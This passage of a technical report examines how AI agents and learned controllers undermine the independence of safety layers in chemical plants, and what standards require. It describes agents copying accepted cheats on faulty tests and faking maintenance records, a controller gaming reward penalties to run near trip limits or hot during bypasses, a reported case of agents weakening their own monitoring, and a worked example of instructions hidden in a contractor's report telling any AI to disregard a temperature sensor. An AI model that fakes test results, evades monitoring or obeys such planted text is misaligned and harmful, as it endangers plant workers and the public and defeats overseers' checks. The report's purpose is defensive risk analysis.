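The rates in the table apply if the AI fault causes every loss of cooling. If it caused only one in ten, the rate in the third row would still be about 102 bursts per million years, roughly 50 times the target.

### Shared data and plant models

Suppose the reactor still has a separate temperature transmitter for each layer, but a program now checks the readings and replaces any that look faulty with estimates from a plant model. The cooling agent, the alarm and the operator's display all use the program's output. If the program mistakes a real temperature rise for a sensor fault, the agent does not increase the cooling, the alarm does not sound and the display looks normal.

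The feed shutdown still works if its transmitter connects directly to the safety logic solver. If an engineer later switches the shutdown to the cleaned value to avoid false trips, the same mistake disables it too (third row of the table). Koelemij adds that authentic data can still be stale or out of context. A two-minute-old value is good enough for a steady reactor but not for a runaway. An analyst therefore has to trace each layer's reading back to the instrument and list every program that can change or delay it.

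An error in a shared plant model can make several layers fail together, even if they never exchange data. Engineers might use one simulator to train the cooling controller, choose the alarm limit and check that the feed valve closes in time. If the simulator understates how fast the reactor heats up, the controller reacts late, the operator has less than the assumed 20 minutes to respond to the alarm, and the valve closes too late.

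### Separate programs, shared mistakes

Giving each layer its own program does not guarantee that the programs make different mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program ran on a million test inputs, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times more often than if their failures had been independent.

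Language models have even more in common, since their makers use similar training text and methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A plant that buys the two best models can therefore expect fewer mistakes, but both models will make a larger share of those mistakes in the same way.

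AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli converts the average correlation φ between k models into a number of independent votes:

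votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a correlation (φ) of 0.391, nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models would never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. Seventeen cases is a small number, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Even so, studying a plant's three AI-based safeguards in pairs may not be enough to estimate the chance that all three fail together.

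How a plant combines the models also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, the best single model on 90.5 per cent, and at least one model on 98.4 per cent. A plant does not need a majority to shut down. If any one model could stop the feed, the plant would miss a demand only when all of them missed it, but it would also have to accept every model's false trips.

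None of these studies tested decisions about a chemical plant, so their correlations should not be used as inputs to a layer of protection analysis. However, they do make independence a poor default assumption.

### How much diversity between models helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models make the same mistake on a true-or-false question. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

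P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product an analyst calculates, and the second adds the effect of shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method of reading the verdicts, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

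Suppose the reactor has two AI monitors that look for dangerous commands from the cooling agent. The table applies the formula to them.

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 1 in 10 | Both miss, if each misses 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 0.26 (different families) | 0.033 | 0.0027 |
| 0.36 (same family) | 0.042 | 0.0037 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 0.100 | 0.0100 |

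Choosing a second model from another family removes about 21 to 27 per cent of the joint misses. This is worth having if it costs little, but the two models still miss dangerous commands together far more often than independent monitors would. The gap is wider for the better monitors in the last column, whose joint misses are 27 times as frequent as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. That column is extrapolated from correlations between models with much higher error rates.

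A temperature switch with a fixed limit would add more protection than a third language model, because the switch shares no training text with the first two models. Similarly, in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, fixed rules prevented many more plant stops than a second call to the same small model. But the switch's limit can depend on the same laboratory data as other layers, and AI that influences those data can affect even layers that contain no AI.

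### AI in the engineering office

Engineers may use language models to draft hazard studies, shutdown logic, alarm limits and test schedules. An error in these documents stays in the plant after the engineers stop using the model.

An engineering assistant might copy the heat of reaction from the wrong row of a laboratory report into the hazard study, then use the study to propose the alarm limit, the shutdown limit and the size of the relief device. All three would be wrong, as in the last row of the first table. If such an error goes undetected with probability q, it adds about 0.1q bursts a year. Even at q = 0.001, that is 100 bursts per million years. To keep the addition below the target, q would have to be less than 1 in 50,000, which no plant could demonstrate.

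Human engineers can copy the wrong row too. But if one person writes the hazard study and another sizes the relief device, the second may notice that the figure looks odd. An assistant that drafts both documents removes this chance, and a reviewer can easily take the agreement between them for confirmation. If 50 plants buy the assistant from the supplier, it may repeat the mistake in all of them.

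Scheduling can also create links between layers. An assistant told to minimise technicians' hours might book every temperature transmitter for calibration on the same afternoon. One faulty reference thermometer could then cause all of them to be miscalibrated.

Human review is only a partial remedy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people working on AI-suggested data labels were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when the correction took extra effort. Redoing a relief calculation takes far more effort than approving one. It is better for a second engineer to calculate the shutdown limit and the relief size from the laboratory data before seeing the draft.

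### When the agent also advises the operator

In the reactor example, the alarm counts as an independent protection layer because the operator judges the situation separately from the cooling control. Suppose an agent both runs the cooling and explains alarms. It misreads a real temperature rise as a sensor fault and leaves the cooling low. When the alarm sounds, the operator asks the agent for the cause. The agent blames the sensor again, so the operator waits.

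Under AIChE's definition, a layer is independent only if the cause of the scenario cannot impair it, so the alarm loses its credit. Without that credit, the burst frequency rises from 2 to 20 in a million per year. The feed shutdown would then have to reach SIL 2, as under the strict Approach A.

Removing all the credit may be pessimistic, since some operators would reject the explanation. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system. The students learned to diagnose faults by hand, then received an automated aid with a warning that it could be wrong and that they should check it. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail before followed the diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

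Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis did so even though they had opened all the readings that contradicted it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) cites earlier experiments in which the share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21 to 75 per cent.

To apply such figures to the reactor, suppose operators follow the agent's wrong explanation with probability a, and otherwise fail one time in ten, as before. The alarm layer then fails with probability a + 0.1(1 − a).

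| Operators who follow the wrong explanation | Failure probability of alarm layer | Bursts per million years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| 20.4% | 0.28 | 5.7 |
| 75% | 0.78 | 15.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 20 |

All four rows miss the target, and none leaves the alarm with the risk reduction factor of 10 that the analysis assumed.

Students in a laboratory may be easier to mislead than operators who know their plant. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found people relying too much on automated advice and four that did not. This overreliance was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work.

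Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. In a flight-diversion exercise in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), one of eight pilots without AI chose an airport that was running out of capacity. With each of three versions of an AI system that recommended this airport, between three and six of eight pilots chose it. The groups are too small to rank the versions.

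Asking the agent to explain itself does not solve the problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong. Offering alternatives may not help much either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers did better when the model was right, but barely better when it was wrong.

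AI advice can also change how closely operators watch the plant. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people handle upsets in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Those with AI advice reacted faster but opened fewer plant displays. Their questionnaires also showed lower awareness of the situation, although the paper's abstract reports an increase. The experiment treated the advice as correct, so it did not test how people would respond to wrong advice. But operators who open fewer displays have less information to check the advice against.

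Training can help if it includes the kind of failure operators need to catch. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), some of the 24 participants experienced missed alarms from a diagnostic aid during training. They got better at noticing faults that the aid missed, but no better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses. Reactor operators would therefore need drills in which the agent gives a convincing but false explanation.

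A fixed procedure would be more dependable. At the high-temperature alarm, the operator would open the reserve cooling line before asking the agent for the cause, so the agent's explanation couldn't delay the response. After a false alarm, though, the extra cooling may let unreacted liquid build up unless the operator also reduces the feed.

### A risk analysis of people and automation

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, tried to quantify this kind of dependence for a gas-liquid separator. An ordinary layer of protection analysis credited the control system, the operator's intervention, the safety instrumented system and a manual shutdown. Multiplying their failure probabilities (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01) gave an accident probability of 1 in 10 million.

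Wen then built a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which one event can change the probability of another. It included causes of human error, such as noise, fatigue and poor training, and causes of equipment failure, such as loss of power. The calculated accident probability was between 7.6 and 110 in a million, which is 76 to 1,100 times higher than the earlier estimate.

Dependence does not account for the whole difference, because the network also used more pessimistic failure data, including a sensor failure probability of 0.105 to 0.215, and some of its figures came from expert judgement. Wen uses "AI" mainly to mean ordinary control, alarm and shutdown equipment, and leaves controllers based on machine learning for later work. The paper's more useful point for an AI-run plant is that people usually step in after the automation has failed, so an analyst should estimate their error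 rate for that situation rather than for normal operation.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that read each other's work can pick up each other's bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules prohibited cheating by writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could either submit code that failed the test or report the fault.

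In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat did not always prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw such a cheat in the record also cheated.

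The nearest equivalent in a plant is a false maintenance record. Suppose that agents manage the proof tests, and the maintenance system accepts any work order with every field filled in. A seized feed valve cannot pass its test, just as correct code could not pass Vaid's, so one agent enters a plausible closing time. The agent responsible for the relief device reads that record and enters a plausible result for its own device. If every second test of both devices were fictitious, the records would look complete, but the real test intervals would double. Both failure probabilities would also roughly double, by the formula λT/2, and the burst frequency would rise from 2 to about 8 in a million per year.

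Vaid's percentages do not transfer to this case, because every task was a programming problem and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In one experiment, however, 33 per cent of agents started cheating without a planted cheat after the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Results also differed greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

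Cheating did not always carry over to a new problem, either. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, against 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39 per cent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

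The route does carry over to industrial control, where a shared record can connect agents that have separate tasks and no common equipment. This applies much more to agents that handle maintenance and documents than to a learned controller that receives only temperatures and flows, because such a controller cannot read what another agent did.

The experiments also suggest some defences. Starting a fresh agent for each job removes most of the carry-over. Warnings from honest agents help, especially early. In the networks, they held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them. But once the record had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. A plant can also compare the work order with the reading from a position sensor on the valve, a check that Vaid's agents lacked.

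### An extended dependency table

The dependency table described earlier lists sensors, logic, power, people and data. For a unit run by AI, the team should add the model behind each function and that model's training data, prompts (the instructions and documents it receives), tools, supplier and update channel. For the reactor, the additional table might look like this.

| | Model | Training data | Prompts | Tools | Supplier | Update channel |
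|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling agent | A | Public text | Plant manual | Reads cleaned data, writes setpoints | 1 | Automatic, monthly |
| Alarm assistant | A | Public text | Plant manual | Reads cleaned data | 1 | Automatic, monthly |
| Monitor of the agent | B | Public text | Plant manual | Reads cleaned data, blocks commands | 2 | Plant approves each version |
| Engineering assistant | A | Public text | Laboratory and hazard studies | Drafts limits, relief size and test schedules | 1 | Automatic, monthly |
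| Feed shutdown | None | None | None | None, but its limit comes from the engineering assistant | 3 | Safety workstation |
| Relief device | None | None | None | None, but its size comes from the engineering assistant | 4 | None |

The cooling agent and the alarm assistant both use Model A, so the alarm loses its credit as an independent protection layer when the agent causes the upset. The engineering assistant also uses Model A, which therefore affects the shutdown and the relief device, although neither contains AI. The monitor uses a different model from a different supplier, but it relies on the same manual and the same cleaned data, so it will probably miss an error in either.

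The model column should name the underlying model rather than the product, because two suppliers may sell versions of the same one. Even that may not reveal every link. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the models. A plant can look for such links by giving its models the same difficult plant incidents and comparing their mistakes.

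The update column shows that one faulty update from supplier 1 would affect the cooling agent, the alarm assistant and the engineering assistant at once, even without an intruder. The plant could update them a month apart, much as it staggers proof tests. But the reactor loses cooling only about once in ten years, so a month of normal running would reveal only frequent mistakes. The plant therefore also needs to test each new version on recorded and simulated upsets before using it for a second function.

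## What if an attacker, or the AI's own goal, works against the layers?

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities works only if the cause of an upset doesn't influence which safeguards are unavailable at the time. An attacker can choose both the upset and which safeguards are unavailable when it happens. A controller trained to avoid shutdowns might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

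If the cooling fails at a random moment, there is a 2 per cent chance that the reactor's feed shutdown is out of action. An intruder can raise that chance to 100 per cent by disabling the shutdown first, or by waiting until technicians bypass it for repair. Suppose someone attacks the cooling once in 1,000 years. The usual multiplication gives 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02 bursts per million years, which is a hundredth of the target. If the intruder first disables the alarm and the shutdown, only the relief device is left, and the figure rises to 10 bursts per million years, five times the target.

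A team can look for accidental shared causes of failure because they act through some part, document or person that the layers have in common. But an attacker can defeat layers that share nothing except that the attacker can reach them all.

### The Triton attack of 2017

The clearest real case is an attack on a refinery's safety instrumented system. US prosecutors allege that Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at an institute of the Russian defence ministry, and others broke into a foreign refinery between May and September 2017. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, they installed the Triton malware on a Schneider Electric safety system to stop that system from working while the plant appeared to run normally. Hart Energy reports that earlier accounts identified the site as the Petro Rabigh complex in Saudi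 Arabia. The charges have not been proven in court.

Some of the refinery's safety controllers accepted new programs only after somebody turned a physical key to a "program" position. Others already had the key in that position, according to Dark Reading, and the intruders found one that was connected to equipment for sulphur recovery and burner control. If staff had left one controller in ten unlocked, a random fault would have had a one-in-ten chance of striking that one, but the intruders could search until they found it.

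The malware then caused a fault on two occasions, and each time the safety system shut the refinery down. The system failed safe, as designed, but it was a mistake in the malware that saved the plant. Several weeks after the first shutdown, Dark Reading reports, the intruders installed a password-stealing program on the server that stores the plant's operating data. Operators who can't explain a trip (an automatic shutdown) should therefore consider whether an attack caused it before they restart the plant.

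CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, judged in *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) that the attackers probably meant to combine Triton with an attack on the control system. Together they would have caused the initiating event and removed the safeguard against it at the same time. Investigators had not found the control-system part of the attack.

Triton showed that separate equipment is not enough if a network connects it. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, the security company Dragos found that the safety system was on the plant's operations network, against recommended practice, and that the controller's key was in the program position. A safety system set up this way could still have its own sensors, logic and valves, and so look independent in most rows of a dependency table.

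The controllers' built-in protections would not have stopped an attacker who controlled the programming workstation. The controllers could restrict which computers connected to them, but that workstation has to be allowed. Newer models accept only digitally signed programs, but CISA points out that the signing certificates are on the same workstation.

### Cyber LOPA

Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, extended layer of protection analysis to include attacks. Their method uses four probabilities:

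- a: a direct attack on the safety system succeeds
- b: an attacker who has taken over the control system gets from there into the safety system
- c: a direct attack on the control system succeeds
- d: an attacker who has taken over the safety system gets from there into the control system

An attacker can take over both systems by starting with either one:

P(both) = c(a + b − ab) + (1 − c)ad

In the example, a is 0.003, b is 0.0426, c is 0.033 and d is 0.28. The attacker compromises both systems with a probability of about 0.0023. Multiplying the separate probabilities of compromising each system gives 0.00015, which is too low by a factor of about 16. If no link connects the two systems, b and d are zero and multiplying gives the correct probability.

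The next step is to find how reliable the safety system's equipment must be, given these attacks. Its probability of failing for ordinary physical reasons, p, must satisfy

p ≤ (t − g₁a − g₂b(1 − a)) / ((g₃ − g₂b)(1 − a))

Here t is the target frequency. The constants g₁, g₂ and g₃ combine the frequencies of the causes, the strength of the other layers, and the chances of c and d. The subtracted terms in the numerator are the part of the target that attacks use up before any valve has stuck.

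Tantawy and colleagues applied the formula to a simulated stirred reactor with real control equipment at Qatar University. The hazard was an overflow that could kill two or more people, and the target was 1 in a million per year. They assumed one successful attack on the plant per 100 years. In units of the target, t is then 1, g₁ is 149, g₂ is 7.6 and g₃ is 117.

| Direct attack succeeds (a) | Attack through the link succeeds (b) | Required risk reduction factor |
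|---|---|---|
| Attacks ignored | Attacks ignored | 113 |
| 0 | 0 | 117 |
| 0.003 | 0.0426 | 500 |
| 0.004 | 0.03 | About 650 |
| 0.0067 or more | Any value | No design is good enough |

An ordinary analysis would have given a required factor of 113, less than a quarter of the factor in the third row. The fourth row shows a revised design with a safer link but a safety system slightly more exposed to direct attack. The required factor went up because a direct attack matters much more in this example. In the last row, attacks alone exceed the target, and better valves can't help when an intruder can block the system's signal to close them.

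### Why attack probabilities are not failure rates

Tantawy and colleagues acknowledge that no agreed data exist for these probabilities. They took theirs from a public database of software weaknesses and from their own attempts to break into the test equipment. They also write that no one can accurately estimate how often outsiders will attack a given plant, and that the rate changes over time.

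More data would not fully solve this. An attacker who finds one route closed looks for another, whereas a valve doesn't become more likely to stick because the plant has improved its sensors. When someone discovers a weakness in a popular controller, the chance of a successful attack may rise on the same day at every plant that uses that controller.

The method's suggested remedy is to vary the inputs and see how much the answer changes. In the example, if b stays at 0.0426 but the true value of a is 0.0046 instead of 0.003, no safety system can meet the target. That error of about 50 per cent would be small for a guess of this kind, so a factor of 500 calculated this way is not a sound basis for buying equipment.

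The formula is more useful for comparing designs. When a is 0.003, making the link one-way, from the safety system to the control system, reduces b to zero and lowers the requirement from 500 to about 210. Removing the link lowers it to about 180. Both changes help whatever the attack rate is, but neither lowers the requirement to 113, because a direct attack remains possible.

Past attack rates may also be a poor guide to future ones. CISA inferred from Triton's construction that its makers knew these controllers well and had spent a long time on development, which few attackers could do. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen. If AI supplies the expertise, an analyst can no longer assume that difficulty will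 keep attacks rare.

### Instructions hidden in plant data

An attacker may not need to break into anything if the plant runs an AI agent that reads documents. In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in material the agent will later read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) traces early demonstrations to Greshake and colleagues in 2023 and describes the underlying fault as a mismatch of authority, in which the system follows text written by someone with no right to direct it. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes this as particularly dangerous for agents because they can act on the physical world.

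An inspection report from a contractor at the reactor might contain an instruction for any AI system to disregard the temperature transmitter. The cooling agent reads the report when it looks up the cooling valve, and from then on treats a rising temperature as a faulty reading. The contractor never accessed the control network. If the alarm assistant reads the same report, it gives the operator the same false explanation, so one instruction both causes the upset and weakens the alarm response.

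Text cannot redirect a learned controller that receives only temperatures and flows, but false readings can still mislead it. For language-model agents, Vyas and colleagues call prompt injection a credible threat once the model reads plant text, and they ask for an explicit boundary between office and plant systems. Researchers have begun testing for this kind of misdirection, and *NRT-Bench* (2026) does so in a simulated nuclear control room run by language-model operators. The simulation has 11 plant subsystems, seven of them classed as safety systems.

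Limits on the agent's access work whether its mistake is accidental or caused by an attacker. Joo and Kim report that in the dry-room trial, two of the agent's commands named a setpoint that the plant does not make writable, and both failed before reaching the command check. The same limits would block such commands from a redirected agent, though the agent could still do harm within its permitted range.

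### Controllers that learn to avoid trips

A controller's own goal can also work against the layers. Engineers who train a controller by reinforcement learning commonly express safety limits as deductions from its reward. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated chemical processes for training controllers, demonstrates this by subtracting a penalty proportional to how far the process exceeds its limits. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), engineers handle most process control constraints this way in practice, even though methods for stricter constraints exist.

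A penalty of this kind discourages trips but does not forbid them. Suppose the reactor produces more when it runs hotter, and the controller loses $20,000 of reward (an illustrative figure) for each trip. Running hotter still raises the controller's total reward if the extra production adds more than the trips subtract.

| Distance below the trip limit | Extra production per year | Trips per year | Net reward per year |
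|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | $0 | 0.01 | −$200 |
| 5 °C | $50,000 | 0.1 | $48,000 |
| 2 °C | $60,000 | 1 | $40,000 |

The controller learns to run 5 °C below the limit. Although nothing has malfunctioned, the feed shutdown then receives ten times as many demands as in the original analysis, and the vessel bursts about 20 times per million years, ten times the target. The controller would keep the 10 °C margin only if the penalty exceeded about $560,000 per trip.

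*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes staying within a limit on average from staying within it at every moment. A reactor that is usually cool but occasionally far too hot can meet its temperature limit on average and still burst. Process plants typically need to stay within limits at every moment, both during training and afterwards, but standard constrained learning methods mainly keep the average within the limit, and only once training is complete.

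Raising the penalty for trips also increases the reward for anything that prevents one, including actions that leave the hazard in place. If cold feed enters near the shutdown's temperature sensor, a controller might learn a feeding pattern that keeps the sensor cool while heat builds up elsewhere in the vessel. If the controller's inputs show when the shutdown is bypassed, it might learn to run the vessel hottest then, because no trip can occur. The upset would then reliably coincide with the missing safeguard, as it would in a planned attack.

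These two examples are conjecture, and the closest process-control evidence suggests the opposite. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), a language model supervised a simulated chemical plant during 39 upsets. With a reduced version of the ordinary controls and no supervisor, the reactor's pressure reached the 3,000 kPa trip limit in 15 of the upsets.

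In those 15 upsets, the main model tested held the average peak pressure to 2,774 kPa, compared with 2,797 kPa for the full set of ordinary controls. It did so partly by feeding the reactor about 19 per cent less. Across all 39 upsets, the supervised plants produced 6 to 11 per cent less than the plant with full ordinary controls. The supervisor therefore avoided the trip by reducing the hazard, even though this lowered production. A controller trained on a reward for production might instead keep production high and let the hazard grow.

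*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes a case outside process plants. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, so it is unwise to assume that an agent will leave safeguards alone if it can change them. The case does not show how often a controller with access to one valve would learn to evade a trip. Engineers could test this in a simulator by giving the controller a trip that has its own sensor and a visible bypass signal, then comparing the true temperature with the sensor's reading.

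An attacker could exploit the same tendency. Koelemij warns that if someone alters an AI's objective, the AI can keep working normally but towards the wrong goal. Changing the penalty for a trip in the controller's reward before its next training run could be enough to shift the reactor's operating temperature.

### Barriers around the safeguards

Defences that restrict what an attacker or an AI can reach are the most dependable, because they don't require anyone to predict how either will behave. Each still leaves some faults uncovered.

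| Barrier | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No write access to trip logic, settings or bypasses | The AI changing or switching off the shutdown | Stolen engineering passwords; a wrong limit that a person enters on the AI's advice |
| Physical key on the safety controller | New programs while the key is in the run position | Staff leaving the key in the program position |
| Hardwired trip | Changes to the trip by software | A wrong limit, a misleading sensor, a stuck valve or a bypass wire |
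| One-way data link out of the safety system | Commands reaching the safety system through that link | Infected laptops and other maintenance connections; attacks on the control system |
| Mechanical relief device | Any network attack on the device itself | A closed block valve, a blocked pipe or a device that is too small |

Limits on write access have to cover more than the AI's own account, because an agent that can run programs on the engineering workstation may be able to use an engineer's permissions. The safest arrangement is to give the agent no account, software or network route on any machine that can program the safety system.

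A one-way link lets the control room see the shutdown's temperature reading and bypass status through hardware that can't carry anything back. But an intruder in the control system can also see when the shutdown is bypassed. The plant can reduce that risk by switching the AI off whenever a safeguard is in bypass and running on conventional control with a wider margin. This also prevents the AI from running the process hot during a bypass.

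A hardwired trip uses relays or similar circuits instead of a program. In the reactor, it makes safety depend much less on an accurate estimate of how often attacks happen. If an intruder can disable the alarm and the feed shutdown, only the relief device is left, and one attack in 5,000 years would be enough to reach the whole target. If the shutdown is hardwired and keeps its failure probability of 0.02, it would take one attack in 100 years. Neither rate can be measured, but the hardwired shutdown leaves room for an error 50 times larger in the estimate.

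A trip with correct logic can still fail if the equipment it controls is faulty. In one fault that Vyas and Mercangöz simulate, a safety function commands a vent valve to open fully, but the vent cannot discharge as much as it should. A hardwired trip would have the same problem, so it still needs end-to-end proof tests.

None of these barriers stops an AI from driving the process into a state the safeguards cannot handle, such as a build-up of unreacted liquid in a cold reactor. An attacker's instructions or a badly designed reward could lead an agent there as easily as a mistake could. Engineers have to size the relief device for the worst state the AI's permitted commands can produce, or use a separate safety function to keep the reactor out of that state.

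## What do standards and authorities require?

Most of the rules that bind a chemical plant come from process-safety law and IEC 61511. They are older than AI agents but still apply to a plant that uses one. The documents that deal with AI by name are mostly drafts or voluntary advice. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which covers only some of the equipment in a chemical plant.

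### What IEC 61511 implies for AI

The 2016 edition is still in force. IEC's February 2026 set adds no new requirements, because its newest part dates from 2020. Contracts and regulators give a standard force even though it is not a law, and regulators use it to judge whether a plant has done enough. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires equipment in hazardous processes to follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". In 2000, OSHA confirmed that the American standard ISA S84 was such a practice.

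IEC 61511 does not mention AI, so the rules that apply depend on where the plant connects the model. A learned controller outside the safety instrumented system is part of the basic process control system and is subject to the limits on failure rates and credit described earlier. For a model inside the safety instrumented system, the rules depend on the programming language. Engineers normally write shutdown logic in a restricted language, for example by connecting ready-made blocks on a diagram, and IEC 61511 covers these programs. For equipment programmed in a general-purpose language such as C, it refers developers to the more general IEC 61508. Developers normally write neural networks in general-purpose languages, so a plant can't use IEC 61511 alone to approve a shutdown function that relies on one.

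The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, in a table in its software part. A developer may still use it but has to justify the choice to the assessor.

### Model updates under US law

OSHA's 1992 Process Safety Management rule covers processes that hold more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals. Plants must have written procedures to manage changes to "process chemicals, technology, equipment, and procedures". The rule exempts only a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification. The rule does not mention AI, but an advisory appendix counts "computer program revisions" among equipment changes, along with changes to alarms and interlocks.

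A new feed valve of the same type is a replacement in kind. A supplier might say the same of a new model version, but the plant would need a specification detailed enough to test that claim. If the specification only requires the agent controlling the cooling to hold the reactor within 2 °C of its setpoint, two versions could both meet it and still respond very differently to a half-blocked cooling jacket. It is safer to treat every new version as a change, which means settling five matters before installing it.

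| What the plant must address | For a new version of the cooling agent |
|---|---|
| Technical basis for the change | The fault it should correct, and the test results |
| Effect on safety and health | Whether it could lose control of the cooling more often or in new ways |
| Changes to operating procedures | What operators do differently when it acts or stops |
| Time period | How long a trial lasts, and when the old version returns |
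| Authorization | Who may install it |

The plant must also tell the affected workers about the change and train them in it before startup. The Environmental Protection Agency has a nearly identical rule for plants whose accidents could harm the public.

In the extended dependency table, three of the reactor's AI tools receive automatic monthly updates. Such updates don't fit this procedure, because the supplier changes the process before anyone at the plant has considered the effect. They also leave even less time to gather operating evidence than the three-monthly updates considered earlier, so the technical basis has to come mostly from tests before installation.

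The rule is harder to apply to an AI adviser or to a change in an agent's instructions. If operators rely on the adviser when they respond to alarms, a new version changes their procedure in practice, even if the written procedure stays the same. A cautious plant would review these changes too, and its contract should require the supplier to announce each one in advance.

### The EU AI Act and chemical plants

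The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in chemical production. The Act can still apply to AI in a chemical plant, because an AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that certain EU laws require an outside body to assess. Those laws include the directives on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres.

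The pressure equipment directive covers the reactor vessel. It also covers devices, such as temperature switches, that shut a process down before a vessel exceeds its limits. Most of these devices need an outside assessment, so a learned model sold as part of one would probably be high-risk.

It is less certain how the Act applies to a learned cooling controller. As adopted, the Act counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people, and a loss of cooling can do that. But a plant may add the controller to its own control system long after buying the vessel, and the directive does not cover equipment that users assemble on their own site.

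Under the Act's 2024 text, the duties for such products start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so suppliers need to check the current text. From 20 January 2027, a separate EU regulation for machinery such as compressors requires an outside assessment of safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning.

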